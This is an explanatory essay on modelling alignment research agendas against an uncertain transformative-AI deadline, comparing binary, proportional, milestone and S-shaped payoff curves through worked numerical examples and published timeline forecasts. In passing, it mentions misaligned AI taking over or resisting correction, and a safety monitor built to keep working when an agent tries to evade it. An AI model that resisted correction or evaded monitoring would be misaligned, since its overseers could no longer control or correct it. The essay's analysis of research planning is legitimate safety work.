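# Binary and graded payoffs in models of alignment research that must finish before a deadline

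## Models of research that must finish before a deadline

Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend, even when the systems are too capable for anyone to check everything they do. Its many approaches include trying to read the computations inside a neural network, designing training methods that let a weaker overseer grade a stronger system, and looking for a mathematical account of what a trustworthy agent would be. An agenda is a line of research with a stated end product, such as a detector for a model's lies or a training method with a proof attached.

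Alignment research agendas take different amounts of time, and someone who funds or joins one has to ask whether it will be ready before transformative AI arrives. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, uses that term for AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. Such AI could, for example, take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord wants plans to pay off before that point because he expects it to disrupt whatever comes to fruition later. Alignment research has a more pressing reason to finish by then, because a method for giving an AI system the right goals does little good if developers have already deployed, without it, a system able to resist correction. In models of alignment research, the arrival of transformative AI therefore acts as a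 deadline, and nobody knows its date.

A research agenda may be half done when the deadline arrives. Some modellers give the unfinished work no value, and others give it part of the agenda's full value. That choice alone can determine whether a hypothetical 15-year agenda worth 10 units ranks above a 2-year agenda worth 1 unit.

### When the deadline may fall

Forecasts from 2026 put the deadline anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Among the shortest are those of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give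 up its AI ones. The update also puts the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

That forecast had changed a lot in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Anyone who had ranked agendas using the August figures had to rank them again in November.

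*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a survey from April and May whose forecasts are at the long end of the range. The survey asked a panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every largely non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. For a planner, multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

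Recent forecasting errors give some reason to move these dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The panel's answers show the same tendency. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

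Ord advises planning for the whole range of dates rather than picking a side. He argues that informed people disagree so much that giving a narrow range would mean assuming one's own judgment is far better than that of one's peers. Individual forecasters are also unsure. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He stood by 2038 in an August interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, but said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

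The November update is a reason to put more weight on 2027 and 2028 than Ord did. It also supports him in one respect, because even the closest forecasters were overconfident. In August, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report. A ranking of agendas therefore needs a probability for every date, not just a median.

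### The calculation

Let X be an agenda's completion time, the years of work it needs to deliver its end product. Let T be the deadline, in years from now, and V the value of the finished agenda. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that the deadline has not arrived by year t. Ord's figures, counted from 2026, give S(3) = 0.9, S(5) = 0.8, S(12) = 0.5 and S(100) = 0.1.

If the work advances at a steady rate, the share done at the deadline is T/X, or 1 if the deadline falls after year X. The payoff curve g turns that share into a fraction of the full value, starting at g(0) = 0, ending at g(1) = 1 and never falling in between. The agenda's expected value is then

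value = V × E[ g( min(T/X, 1) ) ],

where E stands for the average over all possible deadlines, each weighted by its probability.

There is an easier way to get the same number. Picture the payoff curve as a staircase, with each step adding a little value once the researchers have done some share s of the work. They reach that step in year sX, and they collect its value only if the deadline has not yet passed, which has probability S(sX). Adding up the steps gives

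value = V × the sum, over all steps, of (height of the step at s) × S(sX).

For a smooth curve, the sum becomes the integral of g′(s) × S(sX) from s = 0 to s = 1. The two versions agree because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

The second version shows why the shape of g matters. Survival only falls with time, so a step is worth less the later it comes. For a given X and V, moving value earlier never lowers the total, and the total is lowest when g puts all the value on the last day.

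### Four payoff curves

That curve is the binary payoff, which stays at zero until the work is complete and then jumps to full value. Because it has a single step, the formula simplifies to V × S(X). Ord does this calculation for a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the project keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it. The binary curve suits this case because a half-written manuscript has no readers.

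Under a proportional payoff, value rises from zero to its full amount, V, in proportion to the work completed. Suppose a team tests a model against 200 known ways to make it misbehave and fixes each one as it goes. If the tests matter about equally, completing 100 of them gives half the protection. The value of the agenda is V times the average survival probability over the life of the project.

With a milestone payoff, research gains value in a few large steps. A team building a monitor for AI agents might first produce a filter that flags suspicious commands, then a version that also checks the agent's written reasoning, and finally one that still works when an agent tries to evade it. Developers can use each version as soon as it exists, but work on the next version adds no value until that version is ready.

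An S-shaped payoff rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. New fields often progress this way. Their founders spend years inventing concepts and instruments that solve nothing by themselves, then results come quickly, and the remaining work deals with rare cases.

The table applies all four to an invented agenda that needs 12 years, using Ord's survival figures with straight lines drawn between them.

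| Payoff curve | When the value arrives | Expected share of V |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | all in year 12 | 0.50 |
| S-shaped | a tenth over the first 60% of the work, eight tenths over the next 30%, a tenth over the rest | 0.64 |
| Milestone | a quarter in year 3, a quarter in year 5, half in year 12 | 0.68 |
| Proportional | evenly over 12 years | 0.76 |

The milestone figure, for instance, is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5. Changing the curve from binary to proportional raises the agenda's value from 0.50 to 0.76. The same change would matter little for an agenda that needs three years, raising its value only from 0.90 to 0.95. The curve matters more when survival drops further during the work, and survival drops fast on the AI Futures forecasts. If the deadline is AI that beats top experts, the chance of reaching the end of 2027 without it is between 35 and 65%, so the payoff curve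 would matter a good deal even for an agenda of fourteen months.

The value for the S-shaped payoff depends heavily on where the steep part lies. A symmetrical S, steepest halfway through the work, gives 0.76 here, the same as the straight line. The S shape gives a lower value than the straight line only when the steep part comes late.

None of this shows which curve is right for a given agenda. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues for giving unfinished work some credit because even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could help later AI systems decide what to work on.

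### Two things a curve can describe

People who disagree about payoff curves are sometimes talking about different quantities. Some mean the share of a single agenda's value plotted against the share of its work completed, as in the four curves above. Others mean the chance that things go well for the world plotted against all the safety research that anyone has delivered by the deadline.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) measures the value of work against AI takeover as the change the work makes to the probability of avoiding takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.

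An agenda's own payoff curve can be combined with the outcome curve, G. Let R be the research that everyone else will have delivered by the deadline, and let r be what this agenda will have added by then, as determined by its payoff curve. The agenda is worth G(R + r) − G(R). Multiplying a fixed V by g is a reasonable approximation if G is close to straight over the range that one agenda covers, but not if G bends sharply there.

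The belief that humanity must solve alignment completely or lose everything is a claim about G. It doesn't imply that half of one agenda is worthless, because other teams may supply the rest. Conversely, someone may reasonably think that every bit of safety research lowers the risk a little, and conclude that an unfinished proof must be worth something. But if the proof guarantees nothing until its last step, r is zero and the unfinished proof is worth nothing, even if G rises gradually.

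### What the model holds fixed

V is the value of an end product that works and that developers use, but neither is certain. If an agenda has a 30% chance of being on the right track, and developers would adopt a working result half the time, its V falls to 15% of the original figure. This correction cancels out of a comparison between two agendas only if it is the same for both, and there is some reason to think it is larger for slow ones. Ord points out that large language models and the transformer, the network design behind them, did not exist nine years before he wrote. An agenda built around today's systems could finish on schedule in 2038, after developers have stopped building such systems.

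Steady progress is also a simplification. Research stalls and jumps, and its pace may depend on the deadline itself. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. If alignment work sped up by the same factor, a 12-year agenda would take about seven years. It is unclear whether alignment work would speed up that much, but the formula treats X and T as unrelated, and they are related if AI does much of the research.

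The formula also uses the same V whatever the date of the deadline. In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because the danger of extreme concentration of power is greater on the shorter timeline. At the top of that range, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case. This difference favours agendas that would produce results only if the deadline is late.

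Ord suggests that a year of direct work on safety may count for more now than later, because the field probably has fewer people now than it will have later. He thinks this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the runner-up. That guess depends on his broad spread of dates. If the November forecasts are right, the long option would probably remain the best much less often, unless unfinished work keeps some of its value.

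## Ranking a slow and a fast agenda under different payoff curves

In this invented example, a team starts work today on one of two agendas, Slow or Fast. Slow takes 15 years, and its end product is worth 10 units of value. Fast takes 2 years, and its end product is worth 1 unit. Slow might aim for a mathematical theory of what makes an agent trustworthy, and Fast for a better test of one kind of deception in today's models. A simplifying assumption is that Fast's researchers stop when they finish, although in practice they would start another project.

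Slow's product is ten times as valuable as Fast's but takes seven and a half times as long. On the shorter forecasts, Slow will very probably miss the deadline.

### A deadline with a constant hazard

The hazard is the rate at which the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose it stays at 0.2 per year. To find the chance of getting through t years, cut every year into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is 1 − 0.2/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − 0.2/n)^(nt). As the intervals shrink, that number approaches e^(−0.2t). For any constant hazard, the survival probability is

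S(t) = e^(−t/m),

where m is 1 divided by the hazard. It is also the mean of the deadline, so a hazard of 0.2 per year puts the deadline five years away on average.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies the same arithmetic to the risk of losing control of AI. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 per month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of a catastrophe in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. With a hazard of 0.2 per year, the chance that the deadline arrives in any given year is 18%.

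If the mean time to the deadline is five years, there is a 50% chance that the deadline arrives within 3.5 years, because a small chance of a very late arrival raises the mean. The chance that it takes more than two years is 67%, and the chance that it takes more than 15 is 5%.

### Binary payoff

Under a binary payoff, an agenda is worth V × S(X), which for a constant hazard is

value = V × e^(−X/m).

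Slow is worth 10 × e^(−3) = 0.50 and Fast is worth e^(−0.4) = 0.67, so Fast ranks first.

Fast's lead is narrow. Slow would rank first if 10 × S(15) were larger than S(2), which requires S(15)/S(2) to be more than 10%. That ratio is the probability that the deadline doesn't arrive for another 13 years, given that it hasn't arrived in the first two. With a mean deadline of five years, the ratio is 7.4%. With a mean of 5.6 years the two agendas are level, and with a mean of six Slow leads by 0.82 to 0.72. Someone only slightly less worried about short timelines would therefore choose Slow even if unfinished work counted for nothing.

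### Proportional payoff

Under a proportional payoff, the staircase formula becomes V times the integral of S(sX) from s = 0 to s = 1. Replace the share s with the year t = sX in which the team reaches it:

value = (V/X) × the integral of e^(−t/m) from t = 0 to t = X

The integral is m × (1 − e^(−X/m)), so

value = V × (m/X) × (1 − e^(−X/m)).

The integral is the average number of years the team works before either completion or the deadline stops it. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend the same quantity for clinical trials, where it is a patient's life expectancy up to a chosen horizon, and their appendix derives the same expression for a constant hazard. They note that an analyst could be tempted to pick the horizon with the most impressive result. For an agenda, the horizon is instead the completion time.

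On average, Slow's team works for 4.75 years and completes 32% of the job, so Slow is worth 3.17. Fast's team works for 1.65 of its two years and completes 82% of the job, so Fast is worth 0.82. Slow now ranks first, with almost four times the value of Fast, although the deadline, completion times and end products have not changed.

Under this curve, Slow ranks ahead of Fast whatever the forecast, which affects only the size of the lead. Slow yields two thirds of a unit per year of work and Fast yields half a unit, so Slow leads from the start, and Fast yields nothing more once it finishes.

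### How much partial credit puts Slow level

Few people would defend the pure proportional curve for a 15-year theoretical agenda. But Slow doesn't need all of that credit. Give each agenda a partial-credit weight w, so that a share w of its value follows the proportional curve and the rest is binary. Slow is then worth 0.498 + 2.670w and Fast 0.670 + 0.154w. They are level when

w = (Fast's binary lead) / (Fast's binary lead + Slow's proportional lead) = 0.172 / (0.172 + 2.343) = 0.069.

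When the graded payoff has a weight of about 7%, the two agendas are each worth 0.68. Slow ranks first at any higher weight. At 7%, a half-finished Slow is worth about 3.5% as much as a finished one, or about a third of a unit.

A third of a unit is a small payoff to expect from seven or eight years of research. It might come from handing the work off to AI systems. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that how well AI systems can be directed to continue a line of research depends on how well people already understand it, and that unfinished work can improve this understanding. Whether the improvement is worth a third of a unit has to be judged for each agenda.

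The 7% can also be a probability. Suppose a funder is 93% sure that an unfinished Slow would be worthless and gives the proportional curve a 7% chance. Expected value averages over both possibilities, so the calculation is the same and the two agendas are again tied. The funder would have to be more than 93% sure of the binary curve to prefer Fast.

A single intermediate result can have the same effect. Suppose that in year 5 Slow delivers a milestone worth a share c of its total value, and the remainder comes in year 15. Slow is then worth

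10 × [c × S(5) + (1 − c) × S(15)] = 10 × [0.368c + 0.050 × (1 − c)].

This equals Fast's 0.67 when c is 5.4%. The milestone only has to be worth about half a unit, or half the value of Fast's end product.

The later the milestone, the more of Slow's value it needs to carry. The required share is 3.5% in year 3, 20% in year 10, and 42% in year 12, because the chance that the deadline has not arrived by year 12 is only 9%. A research plan with its first usable result in year 12 is close to binary for this purpose, even if that result is a large part of the whole.

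### Curves between binary and proportional

Partial credit and milestones give some value to early progress. A payoff can also give early progress almost no value without being binary. Let the payoff be share^p, where share is the fraction of the work done. With p = 1, this is the proportional payoff. As p grows, more of the value comes from the end of the work, and for very large p the curve is practically binary.

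The values follow from one another. Call the value at power p W(p), and start with W(0) = V. Then

W(p) = p × (m/X) × (W(p − 1) − V × e^(−X/m)).

For Slow, W(1) is 3.17 and W(2) is 2 × (1/3) × (3.17 − 0.50) = 1.78. Royston and Parmar derive the case p = 2 separately because they need the average squared survival time to calculate a standard deviation. Anyone using the recursion for larger powers should keep all the decimals, because each step multiplies the previous step's rounding error.

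Slow still ranks first at p = 9, where it is worth 0.701 and Fast 0.698, even though a payoff of share^9 is very nearly binary. Under that payoff, Slow would have 0.2% of its full value halfway through, 13% after 12 of its 15 years, and 39% after 13 and a half years. Most people would reasonably call such an agenda worthless until it is nearly done. At p = 10, Fast takes the lead, with a value of 0.70 to Slow's 0.68.

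The table compares the curves at means of five and two years. The S-shaped curve is the late-rising one from the 12-year example. Each pair of values lists Slow first, then Fast.

| Payoff curve | Slow / Fast, mean of 5 years | Slow / Fast, mean of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.006 / 0.37 |
| Share^10 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.014 / 0.40 |
| Share^9 | 0.701 / 0.698 | 0.016 / 0.41 |
| Share^5 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.04 / 0.44 |
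| S-shaped, steep part late | 1.39 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.49 |
| Share^2 | 1.78 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.53 |
| Proportional | 3.17 / 0.82 | 1.33 / 0.63 |
| Partial-credit weight that puts them level | 7% | 34% |
| Year-5 milestone that puts them level | 5% of Slow's value | 44% of Slow's value |

A payoff can also rise faster than the straight line at first, as in Gan's model. An AI company splits its computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research, which builds up a stock of knowledge that protects every later model. Each fixed addition to the stock halves the hazard of catastrophe. The first addition removes half of the original hazard, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so the early work is the most valuable.

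Suppose Slow worked like that. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final model's hazard without protection is 57 times the limit a regulator would allow, so reaching the limit takes 5.8 halvings. If Slow delivered those halvings at a steady rate over 15 years, and its value were the amount of hazard removed, it would have 88% of its full value halfway through. With a mean deadline of five years, Slow would be worth 5.8 units, and Fast on the same curve would be worth 0.92.

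This case favours Slow, but the evidence for it is thin. The model assumes the steady halving, and Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. The stock also represents all of a company's safety knowledge, and a single theoretical agenda may add nothing to it for years. The regulator's limit also brings back a threshold. After five halvings the company has removed 97% of the hazard but is still in breach, because the remaining hazard is 1.8 times the limit. The same research therefore has a graded payoff for someone who counts risk and a binary one for someone who has to comply with the limit. This kind of threshold also arises for the research of a whole field.

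### A mean of two years

A constant hazard with a mean waiting time of two years gives a 43% chance that the deadline arrives before 2028. This is within Lifland and colleagues' range of 35 to 65%, so it is a reasonable stand-in for their view. Their extrapolations for the Superhuman AI Researcher, an earlier milestone, range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

On the binary curve, Slow now has only an e^(−7.5) chance of finishing, about 1 in 1,800, and its value is 0.006 against 0.37 for Fast. On the proportional curve, Slow still ranks first, with a value of 1.33 against 0.63 for Fast.

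The ranking differs from the five-year case on the intermediate payoff curves. Slow now needs a partial-credit weight of 34% to match Fast, five times as much as before. It loses at p = 2, where a half-finished agenda has a quarter of its full value, and on the S-shaped curve. A milestone in year 5 would have to provide 44% of Slow's value, while one in year 1 would need to provide only 6%. A few percent of credit for unfinished work was enough to decide the ranking when the mean was five years, but no longer is. Someone who accepts the November forecasts and wants to defend Slow has to argue that it produces a good deal of value within the first year or two.

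The break-even weight on the proportional curve is 17% when the mean time to the deadline is four years and 26% when it is three. It peaks at about 38% when the mean is 15 months, then falls as the mean gets shorter, because Fast is also unlikely to finish. Anyone who gives the proportional curve more than about 38% weight will therefore rank Slow first at any constant hazard.

### The rule behind the numbers

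Under a binary payoff, agendas rank by their value multiplied by their chance of finishing before the deadline. If the deadline has a constant hazard, each extra year of work reduces that chance by the same factor. To rank equally, a slower agenda must be worth 22% more, compounded, for each extra year it takes if the mean time to the deadline is five years, and 65% more if the mean is two years. Slow takes 13 years longer than Fast, so it would have to be worth 13.5 times as much in the first case and 665 times as much in the second.

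Under a proportional payoff, the two agendas rank by V if both will probably finish, because the factor (m/X) × (1 − e^(−X/m)) is then close to 1 for each. If the deadline will probably cut both short, the factor is close to m/X. Since m is the same for both, they then rank by V/X, the value per year of work.

Slow produces 0.67 units per year and Fast 0.5, so the value-per-year rule puts Slow ahead by a factor of 1.33. If the mean time to the deadline is five years, Slow's actual lead is a factor of 3.8, because Fast usually finishes before the deadline and then produces nothing more. The factor is 2.1 for a mean of two years and 1.36 for a mean of six months. Value per year is a good shortcut only if the deadline is short compared with both completion times. It usually understates the lead of a long agenda over a short one.

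Ranking by value per year can also be optimal when payoffs are binary. The textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) considers a machine with a list of jobs and a due date, where a job that finishes late earns nothing. The jobs' durations are uncertain and memoryless, meaning that a job is equally likely to finish in the next hour whether it has been running for a day or a month. To lose the least value to lateness, the machine should take the jobs in order of value divided by expected duration, a rule that doesn't include the chance of finishing on time.

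Slow can be worth more if its duration is uncertain. The figure of 0.50 assumes that it takes exactly 15 years. If Slow is instead a search for one decisive idea, which could come at any time with a constant hazard of 1/15 per year, the expected completion time is still 15 years and the payoff is still binary. But the chance that the idea comes before the deadline is now (1/15) / (1/15 + 1/5), or one quarter. In general, such an agenda is worth V × m/(m + X), where m is the mean time to the deadline and X is the expected completion time. Slow is then worth 2.5 and Fast, if it is the same kind of search, 0.71.

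The length of a 15-year research project is uncertain, and even a little uncertainty affects its value. If Slow is equally likely to take 10, 15 or 20 years, its value under the binary payoff is 10 × (0.135 + 0.050 + 0.018)/3 = 0.68, just above Fast's 0.67. The chance of finishing early adds more than the chance of finishing late takes away, because a 15-year project already had little chance of finishing before the deadline. This argument works only if finishing early is a real possibility, and researchers more often overrun their plans. If 15 years is the optimistic figure, and 15, 20 and 25 years are equally likely, Slow's value falls to 0.25.

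### Forecasts with a longer tail

A constant hazard makes the formulas short, but few forecasters believe the hazard is constant. If it were, and ten years passed without transformative AI, the expected wait would still be five years. Forecasts tend to have a hazard that rises over the next few years and then falls, since a long wait would suggest that something is harder than people thought.

A constant hazard gives Slow too little chance of a very late deadline. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the exponential distribution that a constant hazard produces for this reason. The post treats a deadline 300 years away as a real possibility even if the median is 30 years, but an exponential distribution with that median gives only about one chance in a thousand of a deadline later than 300 years. The post instead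 uses a log-normal distribution, which has a much longer tail.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a post about how the charity evaluator GiveWell should discount future benefits, also starts from a fixed yearly probability of transformative AI, either 3.8% or 1.9% depending on which of two older forecasts is used. The post calls this method naive and recommends tracking, for each year, the probability that the world has not yet seen a major change. At 3.8% per year, Slow is worth 5.6 on the binary curve and Fast is worth 0.93. The choice of payoff curve did not affect the ranking under those older forecasts, but it does now because timelines have become short.

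The constant hazard is easy to replace with one that changes over time. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives the survival probability at any time as e raised to minus the hazard accumulated up to that time. For the binary payoff, a planner needs only two values from the resulting curve, S(2) and S(15).

Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, yet the tail of his early-2026 forecast is large enough to rank Slow first even if unfinished work is worth nothing. Ord's essay for Forethought splits the forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance that AI at the level of top experts arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. The forecast also gives a 10% chance of a date after 2050, so the chance that this AI takes at least 15 years to arrive is between 10% and 24%. Slow's binary value is therefore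 between 1.0 and 2.4, while Fast can never be worth more than 1.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved to much earlier dates, but their November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A long international pause would produce a late deadline. On the binary curve, Slow ranks first if S(15) is at least a tenth of S(2), so the S(15) it needs falls as an early deadline becomes more likely. With a mean of two years, the deadline has a 37% chance of coming after year two, so Slow needs only about a 4% chance that it comes after year 15. A constant hazard with that mean gives 0.06%. Anyone who thinks a pause that long has a 4% chance of happening would rank Slow above Fast.

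## Counting follow-on projects and added researchers

The comparison so far has assumed that Fast's researchers stop after two years, while Slow's team works for up to 15. It has also assumed that each agenda is funded whole or not at all, although many people who use such a ranking are deciding where to put one more researcher. Counting the new work Fast's team could do after its first project strongly favours Fast. Comparing the effect of adding one researcher to each agenda narrows the gap between them, as long as the extra person can speed up both.

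### What Fast's team does next

Corporate finance has the same problem when comparing investments of different lengths. The textbook chapter *Capital Budgeting for Mutually Exclusive Projects with Unequal Lives* compares a six-year project with a ten-year one by assuming that the company replaces each project with an identical one when it ends.

Suppose Fast's team starts a new project worth 1 unit every two years until the deadline. Under the binary payoff, the first project counts if the deadline is more than two years away, the next if it is more than four years away, and so on. With a mean of five years, the series is worth

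e^(−0.4) + e^(−0.8) + e^(−1.2) + … = e^(−0.4) / (1 − e^(−0.4)) = 2.03.

Under the proportional payoff, the team earns half a unit per year for an average of five years, or 2.5 units. Slow is still worth 0.50 under the binary payoff and 3.17 under the proportional one. Its lead there shrinks from almost fourfold to 27%.

The break-even partial-credit weight rises from about 7% to about 70%. At 70%, a half-finished Slow has to be worth 35% of a finished one, which is high for a theory missing half its proofs. The value that the year-5 milestone needs for the agendas to break even rises from about 5% of Slow's value to about 48%.

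Follow-on projects also make the forecast less important. Without them, the break-even weight is 7% for a mean of five years and 34% for a mean of two. With them, it is 70% for a mean of five years and 63% for a mean of two.

### Falling returns to fast projects

The next project may not be as good as the last. Bigel (2023), in *Benefits and Demerits of the Replacement Chain and Annual Annuity Approaches*, warns that a company may renew a project only once or not at all, and that new technology can change the costs. If Fast's team has one good follow-on and then runs out of ideas, Fast is worth 1.12 under the binary payoff and the break-even weight is 26%.

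Marginal returns are more likely to decline gradually. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that an area with many unrelated problems tends to give logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total work adds roughly the same benefit. He assumes that the problems' difficulties spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. About as many problems then take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000. Solving the harder group takes ten times as much work and brings the same benefit. The result holds approximately whether researchers pick the best problems first, pick the easiest first or work on all of them at once.

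For Fast, the rate at which a team's later projects lose value depends on how much work everyone has already put into the area. If the area has already received one project's worth of work, the team's second project is worth 58% of its first and its third 42%. If it has received ten projects' worth, the second is worth 91% and the third 84%. Later projects therefore lose value faster in a new area than in a crowded one, although the first project in a new area is probably worth more.

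The table applies this to the running example, with a mean deadline of five years and a first project worth 1 unit.

| Fast's later projects | Fast, binary | Fast, proportional | Break-even weight | Break-even year-5 milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.82 | 7% | 5% |
| Each worth half the one before | 1.01 | 1.24 | 21% | 16% |
| Logarithmic returns, new area | 1.21 | 1.49 | 30% | 22% |
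| Each worth 80% of the one before | 1.45 | 1.78 | 41% | 30% |
| Logarithmic returns, ten earlier projects | 1.76 | 2.16 | 56% | 40% |
| All equal | 2.03 | 2.50 | 70% | 48% |

Cotton-Barratt notes that the logarithmic rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and it excludes areas where one discovery matters far more than the rest. There is some evidence that alignment research is far from running out of projects. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. But that is their impression of their own backlog, and ideas further down a long list may be worse than those at the top. For a team doing incremental work in an established area, a break-even weight between 30% and 55% seems a better guess than 7% or 70%.

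### The value of one more researcher

Economists distinguish the average value of something from its marginal value, which is the value of one more unit. *Thinking at the Margin* gives the standard example of water, which is worth far more than diamonds in total, although an extra gallon is worth very little in a rich country.

People who rank research also mistake the average researcher's impact for the impact of adding one more. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated a researcher's impact by dividing a 10% chance that the alignment community averts a disaster by the number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average. Five hundred people would probably have much more than half the chance that a thousand would, so the last person to join adds less than the average. A correction was then added to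 the spreadsheet.

An agenda with a deadline needs a different correction, because an extra researcher mainly helps it finish sooner. If more staff cut completion times by 10%, Slow takes 13.5 years and each of Fast's projects takes 1.8 years. The table shows the gain, again for a mean of five years and equal follow-on projects.

| | Slow | Fast series |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agenda, binary | 0.50 | 2.03 |
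| Gain from a 10% cut, binary | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Whole agenda, proportional | 3.17 | 2.50 |
| Gain from a 10% cut, proportional | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Under the binary payoff, the Fast series is worth four times as much as Slow, but speeding up Fast is worth only 1.6 times as much as speeding up Slow. Extra staff on Slow make a difference only if the deadline falls between 13.5 and 15 years from now. If it comes in year 8, Slow is unfinished with or without them, and if it comes in year 20, Slow is finished either way. The probability that the deadline falls between 13.5 and 15 years from now is 1.7%, so the extra staff add an expected 0.17 units (1.7% of 10).

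Each project in the Fast series has a window like this one. The first runs from 1.8 to 2 years and the next from 3.6 to 4. The windows widen as the time saved accumulates, and together they add up to 0.27. The proportional payoff has no such windows, because a faster team has done more by almost any date, so the extra staff raise the payoff for nearly every deadline.

Total and marginal value can rank the agendas differently. With a partial-credit weight of 75%, Slow is worth 2.50 in total and the Fast series 2.38, but the 10% cut adds 0.26 to Slow's value and 0.28 to that of the Fast series. A funder who could keep only one team should therefore keep Slow, while a researcher choosing between them should join Fast. The marginal values are equal at a weight of 91%, but they differ so little that the researcher's own talents should probably decide.

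For a single agenda with a binary payoff, a small cut of a fraction f in completion time adds about

f × V × (X/m) × e^(−X/m),

which is largest when the completion time X equals the mean time to the deadline, m. If Slow took five years instead of 15, it would gain more than twice as much from the same 10% cut. With a mean of two years, Slow gains only 0.006 under the binary payoff, against 0.10 for the Fast series. An extra researcher can do very little for an agenda that will almost certainly miss the deadline.

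### When extra people shorten an agenda

All of this assumes that the extra staff can save 10% of the time. Some work has to happen in sequence, because nobody can prove the second theorem until someone has stated the first. If a share a of the work is like that and the rest divides perfectly among N times as many people, then

speed-up = 1 / (a + (1 − a)/N).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large N becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/a. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the formula to people working with AI agents. The share of decisions that are new, and so need human judgment, limits the speed-up no matter how many agents are added. On this model, an agenda made mostly of new decisions gains little from AI help either.

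Cutting Slow's duration by 10% takes 11% more people if none of its work is sequential, 25% more if half is, and 100% more if four fifths is. If nine tenths is sequential, no number of added people is enough.

Fast's recruits can instead start a second series of projects alongside the first. If there are enough good projects, a Fast team that grows by 25% this way gains about 0.51 under the binary payoff. A half-sequential Slow team that grows by 25% gains 0.17. Assuming the same 10% cut for both agendas therefore favors Slow.

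Researchers in large groups also have to spend time keeping up with one another. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who at each step either extend what they know or copy a colleague who knows more. Even if everyone always knows who is furthest ahead, the field's speed grows only as the square root of its size, because people have more catching up to do when the front moves faster. Cutting completion time by 10% would then take 23% more researchers. The model is very stylised, but Nunn and colleagues cite an empirical finding that progress per head is slower in larger fields, even among equally mature ones.

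*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is less pessimistic. Allowing for researchers who accidentally duplicate one another's work, it conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort over a year is equivalent to speeding up research about 30 times. If the same relation holds for small changes, cutting research time by 10% takes about 15% more people.

### Researchers who do not stack

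Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, doubts that alignment researchers "stack" in this way, meaning that a team four times the size finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people with the vision and drive to lead research start a new direction of their own and don't speed up anyone else's. He says he has tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in one direction, and failed.

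His toy model supposes that every leader's vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that path. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader began, however many others join. With a mean deadline of five years, the chance of finding the solution in time is e^(−6), or 0.25%.

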